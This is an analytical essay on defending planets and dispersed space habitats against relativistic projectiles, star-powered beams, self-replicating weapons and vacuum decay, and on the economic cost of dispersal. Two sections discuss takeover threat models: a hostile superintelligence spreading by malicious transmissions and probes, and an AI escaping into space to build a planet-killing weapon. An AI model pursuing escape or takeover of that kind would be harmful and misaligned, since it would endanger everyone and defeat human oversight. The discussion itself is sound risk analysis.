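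Ideas travel as fast as software, but they spread only if people are willing to listen. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted by Rendall, writes that disease, war, tyranny and lasting bad values are somewhat more likely to affect other planets once they affect one. Habitats with different languages and traditions would be harder to win over with a single message. Isolation would protect them better, but governments find it hard to maintain. Rendall notes that even twentieth-century totalitarian states could not stop everyone from listening to foreign radio. No known idea has destroyed all the societies it reached, so this danger is more speculative than disease or malicious software. However, an attacker would not need to kill people if it could persuade them to reveal their positions or stop changing course.

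### Self-replicating weapons

A self-replicating weapon builds copies of itself from local material, such as the target's own asteroids, so the attacker pays only for the first machine. If every machine makes one copy a year, a single machine becomes a billion in 30 years. The exchange ratio then falls close to zero, because the attacker spends almost nothing to attack each additional habitat.

Millidge expects such machines to arrive late in a war between galaxies, after beams and projectiles have damaged the defender's sensors. They would multiply in the wreckage and build lasers inside the defender's galaxy, where the targeting lag is much shorter. He proposes that the defender constantly track every appreciable concentration of mass or energy in its galaxy and destroy any probe that begins to gather resources. He considers this relatively easy in peacetime, but it would have to continue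 under bombardment.

Early detection is essential. If the machines double in number every year, the defender has to destroy more than half of them each year to make their numbers fall. A ten-year delay in finding them leaves about a thousand times as many to destroy.

Stone doubts that any defense would hold, because a probe could observe it and redesign itself to defeat it. Stone concedes that most people consulted on the question disagree. One of them, a commenter named Lukas, thinks an advanced civilization could probably find and destroy the weapons before they became a mortal threat. Lukas also points out that the passage Stone quotes in support is about machines that kill civilizations before those civilizations become advanced.

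Lukas's view is more convincing for places where people already live. The defenders can redesign their own machines too, and they begin with far more of them. If a defender starts with a million machines and an attacker with one, and both double at the same rate, the defender keeps that million-to-one lead until raw material runs short.

Uninhabited territory is harder to protect. Habitats that leave their stars to escape distant beams abandon planets and asteroids on which an attacker's machines could multiply. To prevent this, the defender would need patrols watching every star in the galaxy. The patrols would need varied designs, since a flaw in shared software could blind them all at once.

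### Superintelligence and the value of settlement

A hostile superintelligence, meaning an AI that is far more capable than people and has aims that conflict with theirs, could combine these methods by sending malicious software and persuasive messages to habitats that receive outside transmissions, and self-replicating machines to those that don't.

The astronomer Michael Garrett argues in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024) that living on several worlds would reduce the danger from AI, because if AI destroyed one settlement, others might survive and learn from the failure. People could also test advanced AI at isolated outposts before using it elsewhere. But the outposts would have to report their results, and a report could carry malicious software or a persuasive message from the AI they were testing.

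Garrett doubts that settlement will come in time. By some predictions he cites, superintelligence could arrive within a few decades, while a self-sustaining civilization on several planets may take many decades or even centuries. He suggests that most technical civilizations last only 100 to 200 years for this reason, which would explain why astronomers have not detected any. However, the lack of detections is weak evidence, because we would also expect it if intelligent life rarely arose.

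The philosopher David Thorstad is more skeptical about settlement. His paper *High risk, low reward* examines the idea that humanity is in a "time of perils", a few dangerous centuries followed by lasting safety, which some writers expect settlement to bring. Thorstad agrees that settlement would protect people from natural disasters such as asteroid impacts, but he thinks these are a very small part of the danger. He cites Ord's estimates that there is about a one in six chance of a catastrophe in the next century that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, and that natural causes account for only one in 10,000. Removing the natural risk entirely would lower the total from 16.67 percent to 16.66 percent.

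Ord attributes much of the remaining risk to AI and engineered disease. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a superintelligence in control of the Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists", or that people able to design a disease that killed everyone on Earth could not carry it to another planet. He accepts that distance might protect people spread over many light-years, but expects that spreading so far would take many millennia. The delay matters because, in his model, if the risk is 20 percent a century, the chance of surviving two centuries is 64 percent, but the chance of surviving fifty is only one in 70,000.

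Rendall replies that some settlements would cut themselves off. People might leave the Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to preserve humanity, and then refuse all contact. A hostile AI that spreads by radio needs somebody to receive it, so a few such settlements might survive even if most did not. He suggests that ten settlements within the solar system could be enough to make such survival reasonably likely. If each had a 10 percent chance of isolating itself successfully, and the chances were independent, at least one would succeed about 65 percent of the time. But the same superintelligence would be looking for a way into all ten, so their chances might not be independent.

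A commenter on Rendall's essay objected that the AI would not need a receiver, because it could send killer probes. A present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years, and settlements in space would be more fragile than the Earth. Rendall answered that an AI would need strange motives to hunt down distant hermits, who might also see the probes coming and have time to prepare. The commenter replied that an AI might want the hermits' material for computers, as well as the Earth's. Isolation would only delay an attack by an AI that had a reason to use everything within reach.

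Rendall also suggests that some settlements might survive for a long time after giving up modern technology or losing it in a disaster. This could work on a planet with breathable air. In a built habitat, people would die if they could no longer repair the air system, and without telescopes or engines they could neither see an attack coming nor avoid it. An isolated settlement would therefore have to be self-sufficient, with advanced industry of its own.

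Much of the disagreement is about timing. Thorstad's case is strong for the next few centuries, when settlements would be few, close together and probably dependent on the Earth. Rendall is more convincing about a distant future with many self-sufficient settlements, but humanity has to survive until then. Thorstad also sets aside the possibility that AI might end the dangerous period, which Rendall considers a serious gap. AI might do this, for example, by putting civilization under a single system able to manage such risks, but a flaw in that system could become a common cause of failure.

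### Vacuum decay

Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it is not, a sufficiently violent event might tip a small region into a lower state. The region would expand at practically the speed of light, so nobody would see it coming, and it would change the properties of particles and destroy all the matter it reached. More habitats, thicker walls and unpredictable movement would not help.

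It is unclear whether anybody could cause vacuum decay. Lukas points out that the survey of experts behind Stone's 50 percent concerned whether vacuum decay is possible in principle, and that the experts gave much lower odds that technology could trigger it. Stone replied that sufficiently advanced technology could bring about anything the laws of physics permit. Lukas countered that physicists can describe a black hole of 10^100 kilograms, but nobody could build one, because the observable universe contains only about 10^53 kilograms of matter. Cosmic rays have also been colliding for billions of years at energies far beyond those of any human accelerator without setting off a collapse that has reached us, which offers some reassurance.

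One reply to *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* suggests that people could escape in probes flying away from each other at nearly the speed of light. Speed alone would not be enough, because a probe with a ten-light-year lead, traveling at 99 percent of light speed, would stay ahead of the collapse for only about a thousand years.

The expansion of the universe could save people far enough from the collapse. Light leaving a galaxy today will never reach another that is now more than about 16 billion light-years away, and neither would the collapse. According to the same reply, expansion will have cut off the Milky Way and its nearest neighbors from all other galaxies in 100 to 150 billion years. Until then, a civilization confined to one group of galaxies could lose everything to a single event, such as an experiment gone wrong. An attacker would have little reason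 to cause the collapse deliberately unless willing to die as well.

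## Defending one planet compared with defending many habitats

Unlike people in habitats, a planet's defenders can dig deep, use oceans to absorb heat, draw on large nearby industries, and protect everyone by guarding a single perimeter. But a planet is a huge target that cannot dodge, and one sufficiently powerful weapon can kill everyone on it. Moving the Earth by its own radius over a year would require throwing more than a fifth of the oceans' water into space at 4 kilometres a second.

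### What a planet offers its defenders

Rock protects deep shelters well if the attacker does not know where they are. *Large Impacts onto the Early Earth* (2022) cites simulations in which melting the Earth's whole surface to a depth of kilometres required a body 2,000 kilometres wide, more than twice the width of the largest asteroid. A much smaller impact could kill everyone above ground but spare people in deep shelters.

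The oceans could cool the defenders' weapons. Sloan, Alves Batista and Loeb (2017), in *The Resilience of Life to Astrophysical Events*, calculated that warming the oceans by one degree Celsius takes 5.6×10^24 joules. If the planet's lasers gave off 10^15 watts of waste heat, about 50 times humanity's present energy use, a year of continuous firing would warm the water by less than a hundredth of a degree. The oceans would help much less against a beam carrying the sun's whole output, which would warm them by 68 degrees every second even if the heat spread evenly.

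Kleitz's *In Defense of Space Offense* (2025) argues that defenders in space lose the concealment, fortified positions and nearby supplies that help them on Earth. This is largely true of satellites. People defending a planet cannot hide it, but they keep their fortifications and supplies.

*Colder Wars* makes a strong case that a planet could beat a fleet of spaceships. Its telescopes could spot the ships from very far away, and it could build bigger, longer-ranged weapons than the ships could carry. The ships would have little armor and would struggle to shed the heat from a laser.

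But Gwern expects an attacker to send an asteroid or a small moon instead. The attacker could bury lasers in the asteroid and use its rock to cool them, gaining many of the planet's advantages. These lasers could shoot at whatever the defenders sent to deflect the asteroid. They would be weaker than the planet's lasers but would only have to hold out until impact, while the defenders would have to defeat them before then. Gwern writes that it is "not clear" which side would have the advantage, though he is pessimistic about the planet's chances.

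He also argues that shattering the attacking body is useless, because a billion tons of ice moving at half the speed of light would still be on their way after a bomb broke them up. Lubin and Cohen (2022), in *Don't Forget To Look Up*, show that shattering can work against a slow asteroid that defenders detect early. They consider a rock 10 kilometres wide, approaching at 20 kilometres a second. If nuclear explosives broke it up a month before impact and the pieces flew apart at 5 metres a second, the cloud would grow to twice the Earth's width and most of the pieces would miss. The explosives would need to yield about 330 megatons in total, 1/200,000 of the impact energy.

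Lubin and Cohen think this is possible with existing technology, although they note that present thermonuclear warheads would not survive hitting the rock. The world's whole nuclear arsenal could not overcome the gravity of an asteroid more than about 40 kilometres in diameter. Their asteroid is also unarmed. For Gwern's ice, his objection is much stronger. If the defenders first saw it one light-hour away and a laser broke it up as soon as possible, the pieces would need a sideways speed of 2.7 kilometres a second to miss the Earth, over 500 times what Lubin and Cohen require.

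### When one projectile gets through

*Colder Wars* quotes Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Shadow*, in which a young strategist decides that defending the Earth is hopeless because even if its fleet defeats 99 of 100 attacking squadrons, the last one can devastate the planet. If the defenders stop each projectile with probability q < 1, independently of the others, the chance that they stop all n projectiles is q^n, which falls as n grows.

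| Share of projectiles stopped | Chance none of 10 arrives | Chance none of 100 arrives | Chance none of 1,000 arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

*A simple model for calculating ballistic missile defense effectiveness* (Wilkening, 2000) judges missile defenses by the chance that no warhead gets through. The full text, *Simple Model for BMD*, calls this "a very stringent criterion" and mentions an easier one, under which a chosen fraction of the targets must survive. A civilization on one planet has to meet the strict criterion, but it can accept the easier one if it is dispersed across many habitats.

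Wilkening's model also separates the chance that an interceptor hits from the chance that the defenders detect and correctly identify the warhead. Firing four interceptors at each detected projectile, each with an 80 percent chance of success, stops 99.8 percent of those projectiles. But if the sensors miss one projectile in a hundred, the defenders can't stop more than 99 percent of them overall, however many interceptors they fire.

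If an attacker fires 100 projectiles, each at a different habitat, and the defenders stop 99 percent, the civilization loses one habitat on average. This comparison overstates the benefit of dispersal, because the attacker could divide the mass of 100 planet-killing projectiles of 3,600 tonnes each into 360 million one-kilogram projectiles. At the same interception rate, 3.6 million would get through. A civilization with a billion habitats would lose less than half a percent of them, but one with 10,000 could lose them all. Dispersal therefore makes imperfect interception tolerable only if there are very many habitats or the attacker cannot find most of them.

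In the war that began in February 2026, Israel's defenses, reinforced by the United States, stopped almost 90 percent of 650 medium-range Iranian missiles, according to Breaking Defense's *Six key takeaways about Iran's missiles, two months into the war* (2026). The attacks killed 24 civilians, all but two of them outside bomb shelters. Israel could withstand the missiles that got through because each did limited damage. At the same interception rate, a planet would have only a 35 percent chance of surviving ten shots from planet-killing weapons.

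Iran also weakened the defense by striking early-warning radars. About 50 of the missiles that got through carried cluster warheads, which released dozens of small bombs, and the inner defenses could not stop all of them. Interceptors also ran low. CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* puts American stocks at under 1,000 Patriot missiles and about 250 of the longer-range THAAD. Breaking Defense reports an Israeli estimate that Iran still had about 1,000 medium-range missiles.

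Decoys are a further problem. The American Physical Society does not expect the American system for intercepting long-range missiles in space to be reliable within 15 years against anything beyond the simplest attacks by a few unsophisticated missiles, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome: A Scientific Assessment*. A laser defence would not run out of interceptors, but it would still have to tell real projectiles from decoys.

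### Pushing a projectile aside

The defenders do not have to destroy a projectile if they can make it miss. Suppose a projectile is traveling at 90 percent of light speed and they first see it when it appears to be one light-hour away. Its light took 3,600 seconds to reach them and the projectile itself takes 4,000, so they have 400 seconds of warning. It seems to approach at nine times the speed of light. *Pair Events in Superluminal Optics* (2017) gives the formula for this apparent speed as v/(1 − v/c).

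When the defenders first see the projectile, its actual distance is only 360 light-seconds. A laser beam fired immediately reaches it after about 190 seconds, leaving 210 seconds before impact. If the projectile was heading for the center of the Earth, it must shift 6,371 kilometres sideways in that time to miss, which requires a sideways speed of about 30 kilometres a second. To miss a habitat with a radius of 10 kilometres, it needs a sideways speed of only about 50 metres a second.

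| Distance at first sight | Warning | Time left when the beam arrives | Push to miss the Earth | Push to miss the habitat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 light-minute | 7 seconds | 3.5 seconds | 1,800 km/s | 2.8 km/s |
| 1 light-hour | 400 seconds | 210 seconds | 30 km/s | 48 m/s |
| 1 light-day | 2.7 hours | 84 minutes | 1.3 km/s | 2 m/s |
| 1 light-year | 41 days | 21 days | 3.5 m/s | 5 mm/s |

These figures assume that the beam delivers the whole push at once. If it pushed steadily until impact, the projectile would need twice the final sideways speed. The defenders have little chance to correct a mistake. With one light-hour of notice, they would see the result of their first shot only 21 seconds before impact. To save the Earth, a second beam would then have to push the projectile sideways at about 575 kilometres a second.

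Wiblin argues that deflection favors the defender because nudging a projectile takes far fewer resources than launching it. For energy, this is true even when the target is a planet. To make a 3,600-tonne projectile miss, defenders one light-hour out would have to push it sideways at about 70 kilometres a second, measured by the projectile's own clock, which runs slow at this speed. That takes at least 9×10^15 joules, roughly two megatons, or about one 46-millionth of the energy the projectile carries. But it is also 240 times the energy needed to vaporize the same mass of rock. The projectile would turn to vapor long before it missed, and the defenders would have to spread the vapor wide enough for most of it to miss the planet.

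Saving a habitat is far easier than saving a planet. *Orbital Simulations on Deflecting Near-Earth Objects by Directed Energy* (2016) assumes that each watt of laser light gives an asteroid 100 millionths of a newton of thrust by boiling its surface. At that rate, pushing a one-kilogram projectile past the habitat takes about 1.1 million joules, the energy in two tablespoons of gasoline. A transmitter 20 kilometres wide, like the one described earlier, would make a spot seven metres across at that distance. Most of the beam would miss the projectile, so the transmitter would have to emit about 14 billion joules. The projectile would still carry eight million times more energy than that.

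*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* objects that deflection takes a lot of energy. It estimates that pushing a million-tonne projectile sideways at 25 metres a second would require about 10^20 joules. At the rate of thrust assumed for asteroids, the correct figure is nearly 200,000 times lower. The paper also allows 4,000 seconds for the push, which is the projectile's flight time from one light-hour away, but the actual warning would be only 400 seconds.

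Aiming would be harder than supplying the energy. Defenders have a targeting lag too, and a fast approach makes it worse. They would have to aim the beam that meets the projectile after 190 seconds using information nearly 3,800 seconds old. If the projectile had changed its sideways speed by 10 metres a second just after the light they observed left it, it would be 38 kilometres from the expected point, and the seven-metre beam would miss. A laser at the target would also heat mainly the front of the projectile, slowing it slightly instead of pushing it sideways, so lasers off to one side would work better.

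A projectile that steers can also undo the push. Suppose its thrusters can change its sideways speed by one kilometre a second. The defenders must then change that speed by about 31 kilometres a second to save the Earth and 1.05 kilometres a second to save the habitat. Steering barely affects the planet's defence, but it makes defending the habitat about 20 times harder and cuts the habitat's advantage from a factor of 640 to about 30.

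The defenders might instead blind the projectile. This could save a mobile habitat if done early enough, but not a planet, because a projectile needs no sensors to hit something on a known orbit. With a light-year of notice, a beam could blind the projectile 21 days before impact. If the habitat then changed its speed by 10 metres a second, the projectile would miss by more than 18,000 kilometres.

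Distant sensors therefore help both kinds of target, but watching every direction takes many of them. If each sensor can spot a projectile as far away as the Earth is from the sun, about 200 would cover a sphere one light-hour in radius, but a sphere one light-year in radius would take 16 billion. The warning time grows in proportion to the distance, while the number of sensors grows with the square of that distance.

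A fast projectile cannot stay completely dark, which could extend a sensor's range. At 90 percent of light speed, even thin interstellar gas, with one atom in every ten cubic centimetres, would heat its front about nine times as strongly as sunlight heats the Earth. A projectile thick enough to absorb this energy would glow in the infrared, even if the attacker coated it in soot. Yurtsever and Wilkinson (2015), in *Limits and Signatures of Relativistic Spaceflight*, propose detecting such objects by how they scatter the microwave radiation left over from the Big Bang, an effect that strengthens as their speed gets even closer to that of light. Radar might also help, and *Electromagnetic Pulse Scattering by a Spacecraft Nearing Light Speed* (2017) finds that it would detect an approaching craft much more easily than a receding one.

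A large swarm of habitats could act as its own network of sensors and lasers. If a billion of them filled a sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit, each would have about 8,000 neighbors within ten light-seconds, and some would be well placed to hit a projectile from the side. With only 10,000 habitats in the same space, the nearest neighbor would typically be more than ten light-seconds away, so a small swarm would have to equip each habitat separately or leave some undefended. On a planet, one set of lasers can protect everyone.

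### How fragile habitats are

Charles Cockell, an astrobiologist at the University of Edinburgh, stresses that settlements in space could easily be destroyed. Nautilus' *What Military Theory Tells Us About Future Space Warfare* reports his argument that a large enough hole in a colony's dome would kill thousands of people. He described the surroundings as "instantaneously lethal" in an interview with Britt for *Mutually Assured Destruction Will End Space War*. *The lethality of interplanetary warfare* (Crawford and Baxter, 2015) cites his point that early settlements will have to centralize their life support, so an attacker could kill the inhabitants without breaking open the whole structure.

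Engineering studies suggest that air would escape through a small hole slowly enough for a large habitat's inhabitants to respond. The National Space Society's *Meteoroids and Space Habitats*, an appendix to a NASA design study, estimates that if a one-gram meteoroid broke a window panel, a large habitat would lose 1 percent of its air per hour. After a strike by a 100-gram meteoroid, the pressure would take ten hours to fall to 40 percent of an atmosphere. The Space Studies Institute's *A Systems Design for a Prototype Space Colony*, an MIT study from 1976, estimates that with a hole of four square metres, the inhabitants would have 40 minutes before they began to run short of oxygen. In that time, they could reach sealed shelters and patch the hole.

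These studies dealt with accidents. According to the NASA appendix, a one-tonne meteoroid, which carries 8.5×10^11 joules, would cause major structural damage. A one-kilogram projectile at a tenth of light speed carries about 500 times more energy. A habitat can survive a leak, but it would need very thick walls to survive a direct hit from such a projectile. The same hit would barely affect a planet, so Cockell's argument is a strong reason not to rely on a few large domes. That argument matters less to a civilization that expects to lose individual habitats and can replace them.

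Against slow weapons, however, habitats are easier to defend than a planet. Crawford and Baxter, as reported in Nautilus, point out that the Earth's gravity speeds up anything thrown at it. A rock falling from far away arrives at 11 kilometres a second or more, with at least 15 times the energy of its own weight in TNT. A habitat has almost no gravity and can move out of the way. With a day's notice, a habitat 10 kilometres in radius could avoid an asteroid 10 kilometres wide by moving at 17 centimetres a second. To save the Earth with the same notice, defenders would have to push the asteroid off course at more than 70 metres a second. The laser spacecraft in *Directed Energy Missions for Planetary Defense* would need between 1 and 15 years to deflect an asteroid only 325 metres wide.

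### A defensive AI confined to Earth

*Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, a short online essay, argues that staying on one planet could be fatal. In its scenario, several superintelligent AIs exist, and the friendly ones obey governments, companies or armies that do not settle space. A hostile AI escapes into space and uses resources there to build a decisive weapon, such as a laser with a beam wider than the Earth or an asteroid on a collision course. The defenders on Earth could neither stop the attack nor recover from it.

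The essay generalizes from this example that if gathering resources can lead to a decisive advantage, the defenders must use enough of them to defeat any weapon that someone could build from the rest. The author calls the essay a quick draft, and its conclusion depends on every assumption in the example.

Differences in available energy make the argument plausible. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the sun's output, so if the hostile AI captured a millionth of the sun's output, it would have about 2,200 times as much power as the Earth receives in sunlight. *Life in the Cosmic Neighbourhood* (2026) puts the dose needed to cause extinction at roughly 10^11 joules per square metre, or about 1.3×10^25 joules over the Earth's disc. A laser with a millionth of the sun's output would deliver that much energy in about nine hours.

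A commenter replied that such a laser would be fragile. Small pieces of debris can destroy satellites, so an AI on Earth might break such a vast, thin structure with a cheap projectile. The commenter expected the defenders to have the advantage until the attacker could draw on far more energy. The essay's author largely agreed but said that an AI farther away could still gather enough resources.

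The reply is convincing for the early stages, when the attacker has little power and the defenders can reach its first factories. It is weaker if the attacker builds thousands of separate lasers instead of one large one. These lasers would share no structure that could collapse, and they could shoot at approaching projectiles. Dispersal would then protect the attacker, while the Earth would remain on a predictable orbit. The defenders could respond by building their own lasers and factories in space, without moving the population off the Earth.

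### Comparing the habitats

The ratings in the table are for an attacker who knows roughly where the target is. Each rating is for a single place, and having many habitats would improve the outlook for the civilization but not for any one habitat.

| Habitat | Redirected asteroid | Relativistic projectile | Beam weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planet surface | Good if defenders have months or years of warning and the asteroid is unarmed | Poor without sensors far beyond the planets | Very poor against a star-powered beam |
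| Buried settlement | Good unless the asteroid strikes close by | Fair if the exact site is secret, poor if the attacker knows it | Good against weak beams, poor against a star-powered one |
| Fixed-orbit habitat | Good, since a small push makes the asteroid miss | Poor alone, fair if neighbors have lasers | Poor, since the attacker can predict its position |
| Mobile habitat | Very good, since it can move aside | Fair, but a steering projectile may follow | Poor within its own planetary system, good far from stars |

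No type does well against all three weapons, which favors a mixture. The planet would keep its industry, lasers and telescopes, while a smaller population lived in dispersed reserves that could carry on without it. Wiblin thinks humanity could almost certainly place backups in random orbits around the solar system within 1,000 years, and he considers an alien attack in that time very unlikely.

Against a mixed strategy, an attacker needs both large weapons to get through the planet's defenses and good telescopes or homing projectiles to find the reserves. The reserves would have to hide, or move often and live far from the planet, because numbers alone would not protect them.

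Reserves can preserve a civilization without saving most of its people. If ten billion people lived on the planet and 100,000 in the reserves, one successful planet-killer would leave one person in 100,000 alive. Reducing that loss would require moving a large part of the population, and much of the industry, off the planet.

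## The economic price of giving up concentrated settlement

Moving most people off the planet would break up the cities and industrial regions where they now do most of their work. Premise 6 is that a civilization can bear this. The civilization would lose productivity, need a great deal of rock and machinery, use fuel to move around, and face delays that money can't shorten.

### What cities are worth

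Companies locate near each other partly to share suppliers. Two hundred machine shops in one city can keep a specialist tool-sharpener in business, which none of them could do alone. Skilled workers can change employers without moving house. Ideas also spread faster when people in the same trade keep meeting. The English economist Alfred Marshall described these advantages in 1890.

Economists measure the combined effect as an elasticity, the percentage by which productivity rises when a city's size or density rises by 1 percent. *Unraveling urban advantages* (Donovan, Graaff and colleagues, 2024) pooled 6,684 estimates from 294 studies covering 54 countries and concluded that the elasticity is probably between 0.015 and 0.039. At that rate, doubling a city's size or density would make its people 1 to 2.7 percent more productive.

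Simple comparisons between cities give a larger figure. *The Role of Urban Agglomerations for Economic and Productivity Growth* (2017) reports an elasticity of 0.12 for large metropolitan areas in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Part of the difference arises because more productive people move to big cities, and for comparable workers the elasticity is 0.02 to 0.05. However, *Why Urban Productivity Premiums Are Up to 50% Larger Than Previously Estimated* summarizes research suggesting that studies based on wages miss part of the benefit, because companies also pay for good locations through higher rents.

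If the estimates of Donovan and colleagues hold over a wider range of settlement sizes, people who moved from a city of 10 million to habitats of 10,000 would become 10 to 24 percent less productive. At 2 percent growth a year, that equals five to fourteen years of growth. Raising the upper estimate by half would bring the loss to 33 percent.

These estimates come from towns that trade freely with big cities. Such towns can buy medicines and computers they could never make, so a habitat that cut itself off would lose far more. NASA's wheel would house about 15,000 people per square kilometre, more than New York City does, so density would not limit its productivity, but its total population would be too small to support many specialists.

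Cities also cause congestion, pollution and crime, which productivity figures leave out. Brookings' *The economic benefits of cities in the developing world* estimates that subtracting these harms reduces the benefit to 0.1 percent in high-income countries and 1 percent elsewhere, and describes the net gain from city size as close to flat. People who left big cities might therefore lose less in well-being than in output, unless life in a habitat had equally serious drawbacks.

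### Walls and shields

Dividing a fixed volume into N equal pieces of the same shape as the original gives each piece 1/N^(1/3) of the original width and 1/N^(2/3) of the original surface area. Together, the N pieces have N^(1/3) times the original surface area, which is ten times for a thousand pieces and a hundred times for a million.

The total weight of the hulls stays about the same despite the extra surface, because a narrower pressure vessel can have proportionally thinner walls. But radiation shielding has to be equally thick on small and large habitats, so a million small habitats need a hundred times as much shielding as one large habitat with the same total volume.

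Shielding makes up most of the weight of NASA's wheel, at 990 tonnes per resident compared with 15 tonnes of structure. The designers also considered a cylinder for 820,000 people, which would need about 330 tonnes of shielding per resident at the same weight per square metre.

Small habitats can save weight by giving people less room. *Shielded Dumbbell L5 Settlement* (2020) describes an 89,000-tonne design for 200 people, with 445 tonnes of habitat and 60 square metres of floor per person. If its shield weighed as much per square metre as NASA's, it could enclose at most about 1,300 cubic metres per resident, compared with 6,900 in the wheel. Small habitats also have difficulty providing full gravity, which requires a radius of about 895 metres at one rotation a minute. The dumbbell shape helps because joining two small living areas at a distance is much cheaper than building a sphere that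 wide.

The cheapest place for a settlement is close to the Earth. In orbits over the equator below about 500 kilometres, the planet and its magnetic field block so much radiation that a settlement might need little or no shielding, which could cut its weight by 95 percent. But habitats there would be crowded into the region where a single nuclear explosion can disable thousands of satellites.

Raw material would not run short, since housing ten billion people in a million copies of NASA's wheel would take 10^13 tonnes, less than a hundred-thousandth of the asteroid belt's mass. Energy is a more serious constraint. Lifting one resident's share of the wheel off the moon takes at least 2.8×10^12 joules, about as much as an average person now uses for all purposes in 35 years. Dividing the same people among a billion habitats of ten, with the same room per person, would take ten times as much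 shielding and raise the lifting energy per person to about 350 years' use.

### Machinery, propellant and power

Every habitat needs its own life support, and small systems need proportionally more spares. Suppose a pump has a 1 percent chance of failing before a replacement arrives. A city with 100 pumps could keep five spares and have about a one in 2,000 chance of running out. If 100 habitats had one pump each, each would need its own spare, or 100 in total, and there would still be a 1 percent chance that one habitat lost both its pumps.

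Factories become more expensive too. Engineers often estimate that the cost of a plant rises with its capacity to the power of 0.6. By that rule, a thousand small plants cost about 16 times as much as one large plant with the same total capacity. Building a thousand identical plants would reduce the cost somewhat, because builders get better with practice.

To dodge, NASA's wheel would need 3,300 tonnes of propellant for each 10-metre-a-second change in speed, assuming an ion engine with an exhaust speed of 30 kilometres a second. One such change every 8.4 years would be enough to evade narrow beams from the nearest star, and would take an average of 570 watts per resident. However, an attacker there with a whole star's output could force changes of 1.1 kilometres a second. Those would take about 60,000 watts per resident, some 25 times what an average person uses today, and would use propellant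 equal to more than a third of the habitat's mass every century.

People who left their star would also need another source of power. If fusion reactors worked well, the fuel would be cheap, since a habitat using a billion watts would burn only about 50 kilograms of hydrogen a year. Beren Millidge wants each habitat to carry enough for many billions of years. A smaller supply would make more sense, because ten billion years' worth would weigh 500 million tonnes, 50 times as much as NASA's wheel, and the habitat would have to push all of it whenever it changed course.

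Lifting hydrogen off a star like the sun takes only about 0.03 percent of the energy the hydrogen yields in fusion. A bigger loss comes from giving up energy sources that cannot move. Ćirković (2008) points out in *Against the Empire* that a star turns less than 1 percent of its mass into usable energy. The gravity of a dead star or a black hole could supply at least ten times as much.

Millidge suggests treating power stations around the galaxy's central black hole as expendable and beaming their energy to people elsewhere. But a power station would have the same targeting lag as an attacker, so its beam would miss habitats that moved at random. The habitats could send it their planned courses in advance, but an enemy who obtained the plans could use them to aim a weapon.

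### Delay and dense minds

Light takes 43 milliseconds to travel the Earth's diameter and 500 seconds to reach the Earth from the sun. The table shows how these delays limit conversation, and how long they would seem to a digital mind that thought a thousand times faster than a person.

| Distance | One-way delay | Replies possible | Delay as a fast mind would experience it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth's diameter | 43 milliseconds | a million a day | 43 seconds |
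| Neighbors in a swarm of a billion habitats | 0.8 seconds | 54,000 a day | 13 minutes |
| Earth to sun | 500 seconds | 86 a day | 6 days |
| Nearest star | 4.2 years | one every 8.4 years | 4,200 years |

Long communication delays hamper remote control much more than trade, which can survive them, as it did when merchants waited months for a letter. In the plan for the *Shielded Dumbbell L5 Settlement*, people pay for their home by building new settlements to sell. They build with robots that they can control without a delay because the factory is nearby.

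Thinking is still more sensitive to delay, because the parts of a mind have to exchange signals constantly. If a mind needed ten rounds of exchange a second between its farthest parts, it could be no more than 15,000 kilometres wide, slightly wider than the Earth. If its parts were scattered across the width of the Earth's orbit, they could complete only 43 rounds a day.

A civilization of digital minds therefore has to choose between speed and safety. Millidge writes that dense cores allow faster, more powerful minds but are extremely vulnerable to bombardment, while diffuse civilizations are hard to damage but communicate slowly. Like people in habitats, the minds would have to scatter before the first sign of a beam. Even seeing an enemy build the laser might not warn them, since the same equipment could be for sending power between stars.

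Minds that can be copied could partly avoid this problem, though biological people could not. Millidge recommends storing plenty of copies. The minds could run in a dense core and keep sending updates to cold stores far away. If a store were a thousand times as far away as the sun is from the Earth, an attack on the core would erase only about the last six days. For a mind that thought a thousand times faster than a person, though, six days would be about sixteen years of experience.

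### Ćirković's compact civilization

Ćirković thinks advanced societies would stay compact for reasons unrelated to defense. He expects their members to be digital minds or robots, which would no longer have the biological urge to multiply and fill territory. They would care more about using resources efficiently, especially for computing. Delay, limited bandwidth and noise would make their system less efficient beyond a certain size, so they would mostly stay around one star and perhaps bring in material from nearby ones. He calls this model the "city-state" and contrasts it with the "empire-state", which keeps expanding.

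His evidence is weaker than his argument about delay. He notes that astronomers have found no galaxy-wide civilizations, but accepts that this is inconclusive. He also notes that human history contains far more city-states than empires, but admits that this is among his weakest arguments. Even if most societies preferred to stay compact, one that didn't could occupy a great deal of space unless its neighbors contained it.

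A compact civilization around one star would be an easy target for a star-powered beam. Ćirković does not address this, because he defines advanced civilizations as immune to most threats to their existence. In his account, the main remaining dangers are slow decline and internal disasters such as totalitarianism.

He also expects them to be almost invisible, because an efficient society would waste no light. That conflicts with his assumption that they use all the energy in their planetary system, because their waste heat would produce the strong infrared glow that the *Project Hephaistos* astronomers have been looking for.

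Still, his argument applies mainly to people and machines that have to work together. Backup stores do not take part in the thinking, so delay matters little for them. A compact civilization could keep a few distant stores at low cost, but an attack on its core would still kill most of its biological inhabitants.

### German aircraft factories in 1944

In February 1944 the German government ordered its aircraft makers to disperse. According to the US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947), officials planned to replace 27 main plants with 729 small ones and had about 300 by the end of the war. Engine makers spread from about 51 sites to 249 between April and August 1944.

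One industry official estimated that dispersal required 20 percent more workers, including people to move, inspect and track parts. Experienced managers were scarce, and each new site needed its own assembly tools, which toolmakers could not produce fast enough. Changing an aircraft's design became almost impossible. The manufacturer Junkers said that moving its engine production into tunnels delayed output by three months.

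The US Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that bombing reduced German aircraft production by about 18,000 between July 1943 and December 1944, when Germany built 53,000. About half of the loss came from damage to factories and half from dispersal and the inefficiency that followed. Dispersal therefore reduced production by about 13 percent of what the industry could have built. The Survey thought that Germany would probably have lost at least as many aircraft if it had not dispersed.

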